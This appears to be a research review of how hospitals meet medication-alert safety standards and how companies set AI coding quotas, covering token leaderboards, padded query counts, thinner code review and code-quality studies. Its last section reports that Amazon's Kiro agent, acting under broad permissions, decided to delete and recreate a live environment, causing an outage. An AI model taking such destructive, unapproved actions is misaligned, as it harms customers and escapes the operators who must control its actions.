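Holmgren and Bates found no sign that hospitals below the cutoff had started producing a larger number of useless alerts, although Goodhart's law suggests that hospitals would switch on every alert they had to raise their scores. They tested this with harmless orders that should not trigger a warning. The finding doesn't show that patients benefited, but it is a much better result than the scanning target could guarantee, since a nurse can meet that target by scanning spare wristbands.

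The Leapfrog Group's 2026 standard requires hospitals to enter at least 85% of inpatient medication orders electronically. At general and adult hospitals, the software must also warn about at least 60% of dangerous test orders, so a hospital can pass even if its software misses 40% of them. The federal order-entry thresholds required only that a share of orders be entered electronically. Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* reports that 66% of hospitals met its standard in 2018 and 90% in 2025.

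Hospitals may now be under less pressure to take the test. Leapfrog used to grade hospitals that did not take part in its survey, and critics said those grades were unfairly low. It now lists these hospitals as "Grade Not Assigned", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group's latest safety grades have far fewer low scores*. This is fairer to them, but it also makes it easier for a hospital with poor alerts to avoid a bad grade.

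### Removing and repairing alerts

Switching on more alerts can raise a hospital's score while making doctors more likely to ignore them. Hospitals can avoid this trade-off by making some dangerous orders impossible to enter. For example, the cancer drug vincristine is meant to be injected into a vein and can kill if injected into the spinal fluid. Co and colleagues report that some hospitals let doctors order it only for intravenous use. As with the redesigned potassium chloride screen, the dangerous option is gone, so doctors see no warning. This also avoids the main problem with hard stops, as long as no patient needs the blocked option.

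A hospital that needs alerts can still remove those with little value. Gunma University Hospital in Japan removed two types that together interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. One labeled a drug "powerful" but called for no action. The other warned that the hospital would be paid less for prescriptions of seven or more drugs, under a government policy to discourage overprescribing.

*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) compared prescriptions in the 12 months before and after the alerts were removed. The share containing powerful drugs did not jump, and then declined slightly. The share with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, so the alert for those prescriptions may have had some effect. The researchers saw no patient harm linked to the change.

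That is weak reassurance, because it depends on how thoroughly the hospital looked. If staff report 5% of injuries and the missing alerts led to 60 injuries in a year, the hospital would expect only three reports and would have about a 5% chance of getting none. To monitor for missed harm, a hospital should search its records for the injury that the alert was meant to prevent. For instance, if it removes a warning about kidney damage, it can count patients whose kidney tests worsen after they take the drug.

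Other alerts are worth keeping but badly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for these at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system. The search excluded warnings about drug interactions and allergies, which left about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted staff. Eleven of these produced nearly half of all overrides between January and June 2023.

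The worst alert prompted doctors to verify the medicines a patient had been taking at home. It appeared about 303,000 times in six months, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. A common reason was that a doctor had opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. The Mayo team classified another alert, about unverified allergies, as "meaningful use", the federal payment program's term. It appeared about 101,000 times, and staff overrode it 98% of the time.

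Deleting an alert can be unsafe even if staff usually override it. Staff overrode Mayo's alert about suicidal thoughts 138,720 of the 141,431 times it appeared, but they acted on it the other 2,711 times, and some of those patients may have been in danger. The alert appeared too often because it relied on old diagnoses, such as depression, rather than on why the patient was in the hospital. Narrowing it to the relevant patients is better than removing it.

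Alerts can also develop problems when the software has not changed. Overrides of a warning about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023, around the time Mayo ended its universal masking rule. The technical team found no fault in the alert's logic. Routine monitoring of override rates can catch such a change, but staff then have to find the cause. Mayo already had a panel of more than 30 experts to help, and a small hospital would struggle to match that. The study did not measure whether the work made patients safer.

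Hospitals can also rank alerts by severity, so that only the most serious ones interrupt the doctor. Co and colleagues describe databases that let a hospital set the minimum severity at which a warning appears. The case for ranking is mostly indirect and rests on the link between noncritical alerts and bad overrides. But severity labels may not help much if the serious alerts are usually false too. Doctors in Alabama overrode severe and mild allergy warnings about equally often. A hospital that wrongly downgrades an interaction silences the warning for every patient, so ranking alerts needs the same monitoring as removing them.

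### Launching the software

Most evidence on how to launch clinical software comes from comparisons of a few hospitals. Several of these comparisons measured deaths, which matter far more than test scores, but the hospitals differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one precaution.

The case for an emergency bypass is the most convincing, because Seattle's children's hospital had one and Pittsburgh's did not. But orders placed through the bypass skip the software's checks, so a hospital should count how often each ward uses it. If one ward uses it for 30% of orders and the others for 2%, the software probably doesn't suit that ward's work.

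The case for introducing software in stages, starting with one site or ward, is less clear. Stanford and the hospitals in Barnett's study each switched all at once without a significant rise in deaths. Staging is attractive mainly because faults appear in one place before they spread, but this helps only if managers wait for repairs before expanding, which Veterans Affairs did not do.

Staging can also introduce errors, because staff have to copy a patient's orders whenever the patient moves between a ward that uses paper and one that uses software. But a staged launch could produce much better evidence if the hospital chose the order of the wards at random. Researchers could then directly compare injuries in wards that had the software with injuries in wards still waiting for it.

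Hospitals often add staff during a launch as a precaution, but those such as the one in Riyadh also prepared for a long time, so the effect of the extra staff alone is unclear. Training alone is unlikely to be enough. In their review, Xie and colleagues concluded that nurses' digital skills helped them adapt but could not make up for poor usability or too few staff.

Testing software with its users before a launch can catch faults that its designers missed. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* describes such a test of an identity check, which revealed two faults. The prompt never appeared for some orders, so those orders went through unchecked. Clinicians who picked the wrong patient could not order anything else for that patient for the rest of the visit, which could have delayed treatment. The team fixed both faults, but testing missed a third. When the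 project began, the check switched on throughout the hospital rather than only in the emergency department, and the team had to remove it everywhere and start again.

### Certification and self-assessment

Federal safety rules have the weakest evidence of any safeguard, partly because they apply everywhere at once and leave researchers few hospitals to compare. For example, clinical software certification came to include usability tests, in which vendors watch people use functions such as order entry.

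A small usability test can easily miss a serious hazard. Suppose one doctor in 20 would misread a dose field. If a vendor tests the screen with ten doctors, the chance that none of them makes the mistake is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%.

The hospital may also change the screen after the vendor has tested it. Co and colleagues point out that certifiers did not check each hospital's own setup, and that the tests of products in real use that the rules called for were "never effective". The gap between Medi-Span's 94% and the hospitals' average of 65.7% shows how much can change between the vendor's product and the version doctors use.

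Hospitals that assess themselves at least examine the software they run. The federal SAFER Guides (Safety Assurance Factors for EHR Resilience) list recommended practices, and hospitals in Medicare's program have had to assess themselves against the guides every year since 2022. But a hospital attests only that it did the assessment, which it can do truthfully even if it follows few of the practices.

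The guides are also limited by the evidence behind them, which varies in strength. Weatherford and colleagues revised the guide on patient identification in 2024, after a search that found 896 papers. They rated seven of the guide's 14 recommended practices as having strong support, meaning that studies had linked the practice to improvements. Six had medium support, which could mean common sense, expert opinion or reports of accidents. The remaining one was a legal requirement.

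When the annual assessments became mandatory in 2022, the old guide still recommended limiting doctors to one open record, even though the best test of that practice, a trial published in 2019, had found no benefit. Hospitals had to check themselves against this recommendation for at least two years. The revision fixed the problem, but the delay shows why safety rules need regular review.

CMS's 2026 program guide still includes the self-assessment requirement but does not cover vendors' usability tests, which fall under separate certification rules.

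Co and colleagues want to require every hospital to take the Leapfrog test each year and report the result. They note that hospitals that take it repeatedly tend to improve, although some of the improvement may come from learning how the test works. A required test would still not count injuries, but unlike an attestation, it would reveal a hospital whose software lets through most of the dangerous orders.

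## How are AI coding quotas set, and how do engineers respond?

Some software companies merely expect their engineers to use AI, while at least one has fired people for not setting it up. The federal government published its thresholds for hospitals, but most of the companies' rules became public through leaked memos or unnamed employees. The table starts with the mildest:

| Company | Made public | Requirement | Consequence | Who described it |
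|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify | April 2025 | Use AI as a normal part of the job | Questions about AI use in performance reviews | The chief executive, in a memo |
| Amazon | 2026 | 80% of developers use AI for coding at least once a week | None announced | Unnamed employees |
| Salesforce | April 2026 | Spend at least $170 a month on two AI coding tools | A flag for low use | An unnamed engineer |
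| Meta | November 2025 | Show "AI-driven impact" from 2026 | Performance rating | The head of personnel, in an internal memo |
| An internet company in Shenzhen | June 2026 | Have AI write over 80% of one's code | Quarterly performance rating | A news report that does not name the company |
| Coinbase | August 2025 | Set up AI coding tools by the end of the week | Dismissal, without a good reason for missing the deadline | The chief executive, in a podcast interview |

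Telecomlive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding* credits the target to the Financial Times, which heard about it from employees. According to Fortune (May 2026), Amazon told staff that their token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several employees worried that managers were watching it anyway. Staff who don't believe this assurance may feel much the same pressure as they would under an official penalty.

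Amazon also tried to decide which tool its engineers used. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes a November 2025 memo in which Amazon steered them toward Kiro, its own product. Some engineers complained that they could not freely use Claude Code, Anthropic's rival tool, which Amazon was promoting to its customers. Amazon later opened access to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but said that 83% of its engineers were using Kiro, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*. Unlike hospitals, which normally bought their order-entry software from outside vendors, Amazon sells the tool it promotes to its staff, so high internal use may also help it sell Kiro.

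Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, attributes the same motive to Chinese technology companies. It is also the source for the 80% rule in Shenzhen. The head of AI models at the electronics company Xiaomi said publicly that team members who had fewer than 100 AI conversations a day could resign.

Meta's policy is the most disputed. HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025) describes the memo that announced it, and eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that it was fully active by February 2026. WIRED reports that reviews considered how much employees used AI in their daily work, although the policy's term "AI-driven impact" suggests a measure of results. A Meta spokesperson said the company had always judged people on their contributions.

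### What the usage counts miss

A weekly target like Amazon's can hide large differences in use. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, counted the days on which developers at a large software company used the coding tool GitHub Copilot over eight weeks. The median was 33 days for heavier users and 5.5 days for lighter users from the same teams. A developer who used Copilot on five days, each in a different week, would still have counted as a weekly user in five of the eight weeks. The data covered only Copilot, so a developer who worked all day with another AI tool would have looked like a light user.

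A token count can rise because the work is hard or because the engineer is wasting tokens. Farhan Thawar, Shopify's head of engineering, told Gergely Orosz that he found it more useful to look at whose tokens cost the most per unit, because those engineers turned out to be doing in-depth work. The interview appeared in *The Pulse* (2026), part of a newsletter for software engineers that is also the source for the Salesforce minimum.

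The share of code that AI wrote is hard even to define. At one Shenzhen company, programmers posted screenshots in a group chat every day to ask why the software had counted their AI-written code as handwritten, Huxiu reports. Even an accurate count can discourage careful editing. Suppose a change has 100 lines from an AI agent and 20 from the engineer, so the AI share is 83%. She then replaces 60 clumsy AI lines with 15 of her own. The share is now

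40 / (40 + 35) ≈ 53%.

The code is shorter and probably better, but she has missed an 80% quota that she would have met by leaving it alone.

Merged pull requests are closer to finished work, because someone has to accept each change. But an engineer can split one change into five, and the count does not show whether the code worked or how carefully anyone read it. None of these measures counts the time engineers spend checking what the AI wrote.

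### The token leaderboards

Shopify built a token leaderboard in 2025, the first that Orosz knew of. Thawar celebrated the heaviest users, but he also asked them what they were spending the money on. Microsoft had a leaderboard by January 2026. Its top five included some of the company's most senior engineers, a group that had generally written little code.

At Meta, an employee used company data to build a ranking called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 people, who together used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. Top users received titles such as "Token Legend". Orosz calculated that this usage would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though Meta probably paid much less. Some employees had agents work for hours to raise their totals, according to Fortune (April 2026). People in the industry call this "tokenmaxxing".

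Engineers also inflated their numbers to avoid looking like light users. One fairly new Microsoft engineer, who was worried about job security, told Orosz they asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, even though this took ten times as long as looking them up. They also had it build prototypes only to throw them away. At Salesforce, where anyone could look up a colleague's spending, many developers aimed to spend slightly more than the average. If everyone does that, the average keeps rising even though nobody needs more AI.

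Claudeonomics disappeared in April 2026, soon after The Information, a technology news site, reported on it. According to the closing notice, it shut down because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down without the company asking. Orosz thought the company might have realized how much waste the ranking encouraged. Meta continued to track software engineers' token use on a separate official dashboard.

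Amazon then closed its own leaderboard, saying it had achieved its goal of getting people to use AI. Employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. One admitted to cheating after managers complained that the employee was not using AI enough. A senior vice-president told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," according to *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026).

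By June 2026, several companies were capping AI use. Uber had spent its annual AI coding budget by April and limited employees to $1,500 a month per tool, according to The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are 'tokenminimizing'*. AT&T, Walmart and Meta also set limits, while Databricks still gave its engineers an unlimited budget. Cost seems to have driven the shift to limits more than concern about code quality.

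A cap on tokens removes the reason to waste them, but it also limits their use for careful work. An engineer near her limit might stop asking an agent to write extra tests or look for security holes. How often this happens is unknown, but the risk is a reason for companies to set caps high enough to allow these checks.

### Policies in late 2026

Meta formally dropped AI use as a criterion for performance reviews in September 2026. Its new guidance says results "can be supported by AI or other means". Gizmodo, citing The Information, reports that engineers also learned that adoption dashboards and token counts would no longer affect their evaluations. Some employees welcomed the change, but others told WIRED they thought managers still wanted them to prove they could use AI well.

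By then, the old measures had led to a lawsuit. Twenty-six current and former employees sued Meta in July over the layoff of roughly 8,000 people in May, according to Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*. *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* quotes their allegation that the company used token dashboards, among other data, to choose whom to dismiss. Employees on medical or family leave say they could not build up usage. Meta denies the allegations, which remain unproven.

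Salesforce first set minimums for AI use and later set budgets, though for different staff. Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026) reports that a November 2026 memo limited sales, customer and services employees to between $100 and $1,000 of tokens a month. Even Coinbase now caps some staff's AI spending at $500 to $5,000 a week, though these limits are generous and the company still supports using AI.

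Some employers still require staff to use a set number of tokens or spend a set amount of time on AI platforms, according to a November Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). In December, *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) reported that companies were adding AI to their year-end reviews. One of them, the cybersecurity company Mimecast, grades employees on AI but gives no credit for saving time. The large technology companies seem to have moved away from rewarding the volume of AI use, but many employees still have to show that they use it.

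### A quota of 200 queries a month

The stories about leaderboards show that people game AI quotas, but not how often. The best measurement comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the text of every query to an internal AI assistant that a medical-device company in China gave to about 5,000 employees. They worked in sales, research, technical support and administration, and mostly used the assistant to find and summarize information rather than to write code.

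In March 2025, when use was voluntary, 14.8% of employees tried the assistant. The company then required 200 queries a month. Employees who fell short were warned the first time and fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, after that. By the end of June, 59.1% had tried it. The requirement almost certainly got many people started, though about four in ten had still never used the assistant after three months.

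Those who did use the assistant usually stopped once they reached the target. Among active employees' monthly totals, 12% were exactly 200 and 95% were no higher than 220. Employees also rushed at the end of the month, when each working day accounted for 7% to 8% of the queries, compared with about 3% in the first half.

Gong and colleagues looked for queries that an employee had repeated word for word within a month, and used an AI classifier to identify queries unrelated to work. Together, the two kinds made up 31% of all queries. The true share of padding may be higher, because an employee can ask a sensible work question without needing the answer.

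In July 2025 the company halved the target after employees complained that it took too much time. Branches made the change at different times, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December, so the researchers could compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced queries by 28.7 per employee per month. Of these, 26.0 were repeated or off-task and 2.7 were useful, and the drop in useful queries was small enough to be due to chance.

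That average includes employees who had previously stayed close to 200 queries and cut their useful ones too, while the others made more useful queries. Sales staff sold about 7% more after the change, perhaps because they spent less time filling the quota, but the sales figures came from only eight branches.

The study compared a high quota with a lower one, so it doesn't show whether 100 queries were better than no quota. Gaming a quota may also be easier with coding agents, because an engineer can set an agent a pointless task and leave it running, while an office worker has to type all 200 queries.

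### Pressure and the time to learn

Miller and colleagues studied why some developers used AI much less than others. They interviewed 54 developers in 27 pairs. Each pair had one heavier and one lighter user from the same team, with the same manager, job title and main programming language. This let the researchers ask the heavier user how they had dealt with problems that had discouraged their teammate.

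Heavier users tended to treat Copilot as a colleague and to try again when it failed, for instance by breaking a task into smaller parts. Lighter users more often treated it as a search tool and gave up quickly. One had the agent change 15 files, got compile errors, and went back to working by hand.

Many developers in both groups said that managers expected more output from them because they now had AI. Miller and colleagues describe a "productivity pressure paradox" in which the pressure to produce more leaves developers without time to learn the tool that is supposed to make them faster. For example, if an engineer needs 20 hours to learn to use an agent well and then saves two hours a week, she recovers the time after ten weeks of use. But if her manager assumes the saving from the start and gives her two extra hours of work a week, she may never have the 20 hours to learn it.

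The two teammates shared a manager, so pressure alone cannot explain why one used Copilot and the other did not. Interviews can't establish that deadlines reduced anyone's use. All the participants worked at one company and had the tools available in spring 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since, which may have shortened the learning period. Still, the participants' suggestions are easy to try. They valued days set aside for learning, and demonstrations in which a colleague used AI on one of the team's tasks.

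A quota adds a different risk, because an engineer can meet it by producing code that nobody has checked properly. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analyzed 1,154 posts from discussions on Reddit and Hacker News, two sites popular with programmers. "AI slop" means low-quality AI output, usually in large amounts. Some of the posts blamed managers who had pushed teams to adopt AI tools. One described executives who replied to every technical problem by pasting in an AI answer.

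Baltes and colleagues describe unchecked AI code as a tragedy of the commons, in which people each benefit from using a shared resource but together deplete it. Here, the resource is colleagues' time and attention. An engineer who submits unchecked AI code gets credit for speed, while the reviewer has to find the mistakes. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. The researchers recommend letting developers decide when to use AI, which they think would reduce unchecked output.

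The study is weak evidence that mandates cause unchecked output. The researchers searched for the exact phrase "ai slop", so they mostly found people who were already unhappy, and they did not compare developers under a mandate with others. They describe the range of complaints but do not estimate how common each one is. An Amazon developer made a similar complaint to Bansal (2026), in *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, saying that her job had gone from writing code to mostly fixing what AI broke.

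Some employees may have a reason to leave the AI's mistakes in place. One told Huxiu that they deliberately left its errors uncorrected because they feared it would learn the job and the company would no longer need a human. This is only one person's account, but it should worry companies that tie jobs to AI use, because they depend on the same employees to catch the AI's mistakes.

### The case for tracking AI use

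Managers' best argument is that many people will not try a new tool unless something pushes them. The rise from 14.8% to 59.1% at the medical-device company supports this. A push can also help when a tool improves quickly, since an engineer who gave up on an early version may not know that it now works.

In surveys by DORA, Google's research group on software teams, about 30% of developers trusted AI output only a little or not at all. Conaway (2026), writing for DORA in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, says that a leaderboard of AI use can overcome inertia and give hesitant developers a fairly low-stakes reason to experiment. It can also help identify heavy users who have found good ways of working and could teach their colleagues.

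Conaway nevertheless concludes that the drawbacks of leaderboards largely outweigh the benefits. Engineers can easily game them. Some also reportedly keep their best methods to themselves so colleagues cannot overtake them, which would defeat the purpose of finding heavy users who can teach others. Conaway suggests measuring tokens by team, application or type of task instead of ranking individuals. The argument draws mostly on press reports and general research on software teams, not on a comparison of companies with and without leaderboards. But the group's criticism is more credible because Google sells AI models and would profit from more token use.

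Shopify kept its usage data but renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also cuts off an engineer's access if spending jumps within a day, and the engineer can restore it if the jump was deliberate. Thawar told Orosz that the cutoff had caught runaway agents and revealed bugs in Shopify's systems. Such tracking can prevent harm without requiring anyone to meet a usage minimum.

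Some executives think companies should worry less about waste. In *Our AI agent experience*, Cohen (2026) argues against rationing AI because a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from falling behind. That may be true of spending on AI, but the argument omits the damage from faulty code that reaches customers.

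## What happened to code review, defects and outages under AI coding mandates?

Engineers at a software company roughly doubled their output within ten months of being told to do so, and the share of changes the company had to undo did not rise. But human reviewers could not keep up, and people reviewed a much smaller share of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports these findings from the company's records but has no data on outages. The public evidence on outages comes mainly from a dispute between Amazon and the Financial Times, which leaves the role of AI unclear.

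### A target of twice as many pull requests

The company sells customer-support software and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a one-year target of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit token use. The researchers mention no penalty for engineers who missed the target.

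The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In the first four months of 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026, the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Changes in staff do not explain the rise, because the 246 developers who were active in both periods increased their output by a slightly larger factor.

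Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times.

### How much of the increase came from AI?

The change between early 2025 and April 2026 reflects everything that happened in between, including new projects and pressure from the target. Differences between AI users and non-users don't isolate the effect of AI either, because the developers who adopted it early were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues.

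The researchers addressed both problems with a staggered difference-in-differences design. It adapts the method Barnett and colleagues used to study hospitals that switched record systems, so that it works when people start at different times, as these developers did. It compares the change in each developer's output after she started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

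Suppose a developer opens 20 pull requests a month, starts using AI in September and then opens 26, which is 1.3 times as many. Over the same months, her colleagues go from 20 to 22, or 1.1 times as many. The estimated effect of AI is

1.3 / 1.1 ≈ 1.18,

an increase of 18%. If the target led everyone to open more pull requests, the colleagues' increase removes that from the estimate.

To do this for hundreds of developers at once, the researchers fitted a model of the form

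log(pull requests) = developer + month + *β* × adopted.

The first term is the developer's usual level, and the second accounts for anything that affected all developers that month. "Adopted" is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures the change that came with AI use. The researchers then added a term for how much AI-written code the developer had accumulated, since people may benefit more from the tools with practice.

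Starting to use AI added 0.11 on the log scale, which is about 12%. Accumulated use added another 0.27 at the level developers had reached by April 2026. Together these give

e^(0.11 + 0.27) ≈ 1.46,

so the researchers tie a gain of roughly 1.5 times to AI use. The rest of the 2.09 arrived for all developers at about the same time, in early 2026. AI may have caused some of that too, for instance through better models or automated reviewers that reached everyone at once. Its total effect could therefore be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.09 times.

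In the nine months after starting to use AI, the heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Heavy use may be a result of high output as well as a cause. Output rose by 44% in repositories (where a project's code is stored) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be due to chance.

All these estimates assume that, without AI, the adopters' output would have followed the same path as their colleagues'. The two groups' output did follow the same path in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption. But developers who decided to try AI may have changed how they worked in other ways that same month, and by 2026 few non-users were left for comparison. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, against 22% in the main model.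 Neither of the lower figures was statistically significant at the 5% level, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

Little changed at the mandate date. Output rose by about 10% after June 2025 regardless of how much each developer used AI, and other company-wide changes could explain that rise. The mandate may still have mattered by getting developers to start using AI, since many first used it in the months after the announcement. But the company introduced Claude Code at around the same time. Researchers would need a similar company with the tools but no target to separate the two effects.

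### Did engineers split their work to meet the target?

He and colleagues found no sign that engineers split their changes to raise the pull request count, though Goodhart's law suggests some would have. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%.

At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened an estimated 1.8 times as many pull requests overall as before, including 2.1 times as many for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes, which suggests that the additional pull requests were not mostly routine work. The average developer was active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the overall increase.

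This is a much better result than at the Chinese medical-device company, where employees padded their query counts. One likely reason is that a reviewer normally has to approve a pull request before it is merged, while queries need no approval.

The checks do not show that the extra code was worth having. AI tools may simply write longer code, so a 61-line change might accomplish no more than a 35-line one used to. Bug fixes may have increased because engineers dealt with old faults or because the new code contained more faults. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not have the company's issue tracker.

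### Human review fell behind

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company closed the gap mostly with automated review. The last two columns of the table show what these changes mean for a month that used to have 100 pull requests and now has 310:

| | Share before | Share by the end | Number before | Number by the end |
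|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore commenting on more pull requests than before in total. But the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

Among the pull requests that humans still reviewed, the share approved silently also rose, from about 56% before to 69% by the end. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved silently roughly doubled.

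A reviewer may read a good change carefully and approve it without comment, and the records do not show how long anyone spent reading. But the pull requests were getting larger and reviewers had twice as many of them, so they probably read each one less thoroughly than before. One engineer at Amazon, a different company, had a more extreme impression of colleagues, telling Fortune that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether" (Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*).

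Where people did review AI-authored code, they seem to have engaged with it. After the mandate, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. This comparison relies on the company's own label for AI-authored work, which may be inaccurate.

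At first, the slowest pull requests took longer and longer to finish. The overall figure recovered in early 2026, when the company began sending more pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. This improvement was misleading, because pull requests that received a human review with comments never returned to their earlier speed. The slowest tenth of these took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with at least 63 hours before the surge.

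Whether all this made the software worse depends heavily on how good the automated reviewers are, which researchers have only begun to test. An automated reviewer reads every line and does not get tired, but it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code. It also does not replace human review as a way for engineers to learn how their colleagues' code works. When a change that nobody has read fails, engineers may not know where to look.

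### What reverts can and cannot show

Reverts, which undo earlier changes, usually because something went wrong, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests, and developers' own revert rates did not rise when they adopted AI. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because reverts should have become more common if weaker review had let through much more bad code.

Even if the revert rate stays flat, total reverts increase as the number of pull requests grows. At a rate of 1%, 10,000 pull requests include 100 reverts and 31,000 include 310. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. Customers experience the total number of failures, so a company can become less reliable even if each change is as safe as before.

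Reverts also include only the mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo, and engineers often fix a fault with a new change instead. The researchers therefore checked whether developers opened more bug fixes in the week after merging AI-authored work. Bug fixes rose by 5.3 percentage points, but new features also rose by 4.8 points, which suggests that developers were busier in general rather than fixing the AI's mistakes. The check is rough because it could not link a fix to the change that caused the fault, and it missed fixes by anyone other than the original author.

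The study's biggest gaps are incidents and maintainability. It did not count incidents, which are failures in live use such as outages or data loss. Maintainability is how easily engineers can understand and change the code later. A badly structured change can work perfectly when it merges but cause a week of extra work two years later, well after the study ended.

Other companies measure even less. Uber found that engineers who used AI agents on at least 20 days a month opened 52% more pull requests than the others, but its analysis did not cover product quality (Orosz, 2026, *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*).

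### Studies of code quality

Studies of whether AI-written code is harder to maintain have produced mixed results. The largest, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), shows that many faults persist. It covers 302,600 commits (saved sets of code changes) that carried a visible sign of AI authorship, from more than 6,000 public projects. The researchers used static analysis, which scans code for known problems without running it, on the files before and after each commit, then checked whether each new problem was still present in the latest version of the project.

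Depending on the AI tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the tracked problems were still in the code. In one case, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant without defining it, so the program crashed when it reached that line. The fault stayed in the project for more than three weeks before a person fixed it.

About 89% of the problems were much milder "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain but do not necessarily break it. The study followed only AI-authored commits, so it cannot show whether people would have introduced fewer problems or fixed them sooner. The survival rate also depends partly on timing, because recently introduced problems have had little time to disappear.

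Liu and colleagues also summarize an earlier study by Hao He and others of 807 projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor. Development sped up temporarily, but the code became more complex and stayed that way. The study used the same staggered design as the later study of the company with the doubling target, so it has the comparison that a count of AI-written faults lacks.

According to He and colleagues, an experiment by Markus Borg and others found no maintainability penalty when developers later had to extend code that someone else had written with AI. This is more direct evidence than a complexity score, because the experiment measured people doing maintenance work. But a controlled experiment can't reproduce what happens when hundreds of engineers add AI-written changes to the same system for years. Both results could be right if each piece of AI-written code is easy enough to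 change but projects accumulate too much of it.

The most alarming figures come from companies that sell remedies. Nolan reports three of them:

- CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-authored code as in human-written code, in a sample of 470 pull requests.
- Apiiro, a security company, reported that developers using AI introduced roughly ten times as many security issues as those who did not.
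- Fastly, which sells internet infrastructure, surveyed developers in July 2025. Nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of junior ones.

These companies profit if customers worry about AI-written code, though they may well have measured carefully. The number of security issues per developer also rises when developers write more code, even if each line is as safe as before.

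Comparisons of AI and human code are also weakened because much AI-written code is hard to identify. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but only 28,154 (3.3%) came from the tool's own account. A researcher who looked only for that account would count nearly all the rest as human work, which would make any difference between the two groups harder to detect.

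None of these studies compared developers under a mandate with developers who could choose whether to use AI. Models have improved considerably since much of this code was written, so current error rates may be lower.

### The December 2025 outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a cost-tracking tool for Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers went down in one AWS region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Four people told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro agent make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (GeekWire). A senior AWS employee called the outages involving AI tools "small but entirely foreseeable".

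Amazon replied that the cause was user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It called the interruption brief and said no customers had contacted it about it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the employee had broader permissions than expected. The newspaper also reported a second AWS outage linked to AI. Amazon denied this, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened in another part of the company.

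The two accounts of the December outage agree that it involved an AI tool and an engineer with too much access, and differ mainly over which to call the cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the system by hand. But a person would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system, and an agent that does not need approval may not. Excessive permissions are therefore more dangerous when an agent can use them. Amazon's response, which included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, makes sense under either account.

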